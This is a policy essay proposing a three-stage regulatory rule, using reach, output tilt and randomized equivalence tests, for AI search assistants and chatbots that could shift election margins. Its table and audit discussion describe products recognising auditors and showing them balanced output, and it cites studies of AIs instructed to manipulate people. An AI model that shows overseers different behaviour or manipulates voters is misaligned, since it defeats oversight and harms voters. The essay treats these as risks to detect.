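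In April 2025, OpenAI decided to handle persuasion outside its Preparedness Framework, through its rules for model behavior, limits on using its products for political campaigns, and investigations of misuse. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists five criteria for the risks that the framework tracks: they must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. OpenAI does not explain in the announcement which of these criteria persuasion fails. Small shifts that build up over months are not instantaneous, but if they changed an election result, it would be very hard to undo. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI may now see persuasion as a matter for society and regulators.

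### Four possible triggers

A regulator could set a numerical threshold for oversight based on how many people use a product, how slanted its output is, how much it shifts people's opinions in an experiment, or how many votes it probably changes.

| Trigger | Who can measure it | How a company could game it | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | The company, or anyone who surveys voters | Count users narrowly, or split one service into several | Large services with balanced output | Small services that matter in one local race |
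| Tilt of output | Outside auditors, more accurately with company data | Recognise the auditors and show them balanced pages | Lopsided output that reflects lopsided evidence | Slants in emphasis, or changes between audits |
| Shift per exposure | Anyone who can recruit enough participants | Choose topics on which people rarely change their minds | Accurate answers that teach people something | Small shifts that build up over months |
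| Change in margin | The company, or researchers with its usage data | Assume that few voters use the product or that effects fade fast | Harmless products judged by worst-case assumptions | Several products that each stay just under the limit |

Reach is the easiest to measure, but a single figure for the whole EU is too crude for national elections. Denmark, Finland and Ireland have about 17 million people between them, so a service that every voter in all three relied on would have far fewer than 45 million users. A better measure is the share of voters who use the product to learn about a particular election, which a survey can estimate without the company's help.

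Companies control tilt more directly than any other quantity, but its measured value depends on the baseline, as with the ten-result page that gave candidate A 68% of the weight. A single audit can also go out of date overnight, as when chatbots' answers changed abruptly twice in September 2024. Collecting pages every day from a changing sample of real users would catch such changes and make it harder for a company to recognise the auditors.

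Experiments on shift per exposure already have a nearly standard design. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (Helen King, 2026) describes nine Google DeepMind studies in Britain, the United States and India. The researchers compared groups given an AI instructed to manipulate people, an AI without such instructions, or no AI, and measured both attitudes and behaviour. The full paper, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), covers 10,101 participants, and Google DeepMind has released the materials so others can repeat the method.

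The results also show that a test like this would be easy to game. Success at manipulating people on one subject did not predict success on another, and the AI did worst on health. A company could get a reassuring result by testing its model only on health questions, and a critic could get an alarming one by asking people about candidates they had never heard of. A regulator would have to choose the topics, and they would have to resemble those in the coming election. King herself cautions that behaviour in these laboratory studies may not predict behaviour elsewhere.

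A shift in opinion is also not always a sign of harm. King distinguishes manipulation from persuasion that uses facts to help people choose in their own interest, but either could move opinion by five points. Comparing the real product with a balanced version of it, as in the chatbot experiment on social media, avoids much of this problem.

The change in margin matters most for an election, but it is the hardest to estimate. In the worked example on AI use in American elections, estimates ranged from 20,000 to 1,170,000 votes depending on the assumptions. With a nearly sixtyfold range, whoever chose the assumptions would have enormous power over whether oversight was triggered. Judging products one at a time could also miss a combined effect. Five chatbots that each moved the margin by 0.09 points in the same direction would all stay under a limit of 0.1 points, but together they would move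 it by 0.45 points.

### A rule in three stages

A regulator could use the cheap measurements to decide when the expensive ones are worth paying for. The numbers below are only illustrations.

| Measurement | Threshold | What it starts |
|---|---|---|
| Share of voters who use the product to learn about the election | 10% | An independent audit of its output |
| Tilt, measured against two published baselines | At least 10 points in the same direction on both | A randomized test |
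| Change in margin, estimated from the test | A 90% interval that cannot exclude 0.1 points | Remedies |

The 10% threshold for reach is roughly the proportion of the population used in the DSA, but it applies to each election separately. A product must tilt relative to two baselines before a test is required: equal treatment of the candidates and the balance of all relevant sources. A product that merely reflects what people have published therefore would not lead to a test. For example, the page with 68% for candidate A would not lead to one, because 68% of the relevant pages favoured A.

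Suppose 21% of voters use a particular AI search assistant to learn about an election. That is above 10%, so auditors collect its answers. They find that the answers give candidate A 65% of the weight, while 54% of relevant sources favour A. The tilt is 15 points measured against equal treatment and 11 points measured against the available sources, so the regulator orders a test.

Researchers recruit undecided voters who use the assistant. For several weeks, half of them get the normal product and half get a version with balanced answers. Everyone then says how they plan to vote. The test uses the real product over a realistic period, so the measured shift already reflects its actual tilt, some fading and whatever else people saw. The formula for scaling up a shift then needs only three terms:

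Change in margin = 2 × reach × undecided share × shift

If 10% of voters are undecided, each point of shift changes the margin by 2 × 0.21 × 0.10 = 0.042 points. The limit of 0.1 points therefore allows a shift of up to 2.4 points among the people in the test.

The test has to end some weeks before election day to leave time for remedies, and the shift could grow or fade in those weeks. The simplest remedy is to give everyone the balanced version, since it already exists. For search results, the regulator could require alternating results or alerts that name the favoured candidate. Warnings failed in the experiment on writing assistants, so the company would have to change the assistant's suggestions.

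### Making the company show that the effect is small

An ordinary significance test is a bad basis for clearing a product. Small studies often miss real effects, so a company could get its product cleared just by running a small study.

Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof. The researchers start by assuming that the effect is at least as large as the limit, and the company passes only if the data are good enough to reject that assumption. Drug regulators use this method to check that the body absorbs a generic medicine the same way as the original.

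In the example, the researchers would run two tests, each at the 5% significance level. One checks whether the data rule out a change of 0.1 points or more towards candidate A, and the other does the same for candidate B. The company passes if the data rule out both. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −0.1 and 0.1.

The table shows four possible results for the AI search assistant.

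| People in each group | Measured shift | 90% interval for the change in margin | Does an ordinary test find an effect? | Does the company pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.5 points | −0.20 to 0.24 | No | No |
| 7,600 | 0.5 points | −0.04 to 0.08 | No | Yes |
| 7,600 | 1.2 points | −0.01 to 0.11 | No | No |
| 50,000 | 1.0 point | 0.02 to 0.06 | Yes | Yes |

The study with 500 people per group is too small to show that the assistant is safe, so the company fails even though an ordinary test would have found nothing wrong. The largest study finds a real effect, but the company passes because the effect is clearly below the limit.

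A product with no effect would still fail by chance about one time in five with 7,600 people per group, and about one time in 20 with 11,500. A product whose true effect is exactly at the limit would pass at most one time in 20. It makes sense for the company to pay for the study, because it can lower its own risk of a false alarm by making the study larger. Even at $150 per person, which Facebook users received for staying off the platform for six weeks, payments for a study with 7,600 people per group would total about $2.3 million.

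Products with greater reach would need larger studies. If half of all voters used the assistant, the largest permitted shift would fall to 1 point, and the study would need about 43,000 people per group. That is a lot of undecided voters, but a product with so many users has a large pool to recruit from.

The code of practice already contains a similar idea. A company can avoid some duties, such as outside testing, if it shows that its model is no riskier than one that already counts as safe. It must compare the two models' scores on relevant tests and leave a safety margin for uncertainty. However, those scores measure what a model can do, not how it affects its users.

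Equivalence testing removes the reward for careless measurement, because random error widens the interval and makes the company more likely to fail. But a company could still cheat by recruiting people who hardly use the product, or by quietly making the normal version more balanced during the test. Either would shrink the measured shift without widening the interval. Independent researchers would therefore have to choose the participants and save what each group saw, and the company would have to report every change to its system. Without these safeguards, disputes can arise like the one over Meta's 63 emergency changes during the 2020 Facebook experiments.

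### Objections

Critics can fairly say that the rule assumes a neutral baseline that does not exist. Using two baselines avoids the worst mistakes of each, but if most of the press favours one candidate, a search engine could favour that candidate just as strongly without being tested. The best a regulator can do is publish its baselines before the campaign and apply them to every product. Limiting the rule to candidates and ballot questions, where equal treatment makes most sense, would also help.

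The objection from free expression is harder to answer. Newspapers endorse candidates, and few people in a democracy want a regulator to stop them. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about which posts to show as protected expression, though it left open the case of feeds that respond only to how users behave. Effect size cannot justify treating a search engine differently from a news outlet, because DellaVigna and Kaplan's estimate for Fox News implies a change in margin of 0.8 to 1.4 points, at least eight times the limit in the example.

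A better justification is that people usually know when they are watching a partisan channel, and can discount what it tells them or change the channel. Someone reading a search summary has no such signal and may believe that nobody has chosen a side. This suggests that a company should be able to avoid the rule by openly declaring that its product favours a party. Disclosure doesn't fully solve the problem, because people who saw a label on every slanted search result still shifted by 6.5 points. But if voters have been told about a slant and keep using the product, a government should be slow to override their choice. The audit and the test also restrict very little speech, since they only measure what the product does.

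A government could also abuse the rule. The party in power has a strong incentive to find that search engines and chatbots favour its opponents. If state media produced 80% of a country's political coverage, a search engine that gave the opposition half the page would look heavily biased by the standard of available sources. The second baseline, equal treatment, protects the search engine here because the page is balanced by that standard. Other safeguards are to fix the numbers in law, give the audits to a body that ministers do not control, and publish the saved pages so that anyone can repeat the analysis. None of these would stop a government that ignores its own courts. Where that is a real danger, it would be safer to publish the audits and give nobody the power to order remedies.

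A change of 0.1 points matters only in a near-tie, and nobody knows before an election how close it will be, so regulators can base the limit on how often close elections occur. About a quarter of national elections have margins under 3%. If those margins are spread evenly, about 0.8% of elections are closer than 0.1 points. A tilt exactly at the limit would favour the trailing candidate in roughly half of those. It would therefore change the winner of about one national election in 240, and legislators can debate whether that is too many.

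But they cannot reduce the risk to zero. With the same reach and undecided share as in the example, a test that could rule out a change as small as Bush's 0.009-point margin in Florida in 2000 would need about 930,000 undecided users in each group, and Florida would have had only about 126,000 in total.
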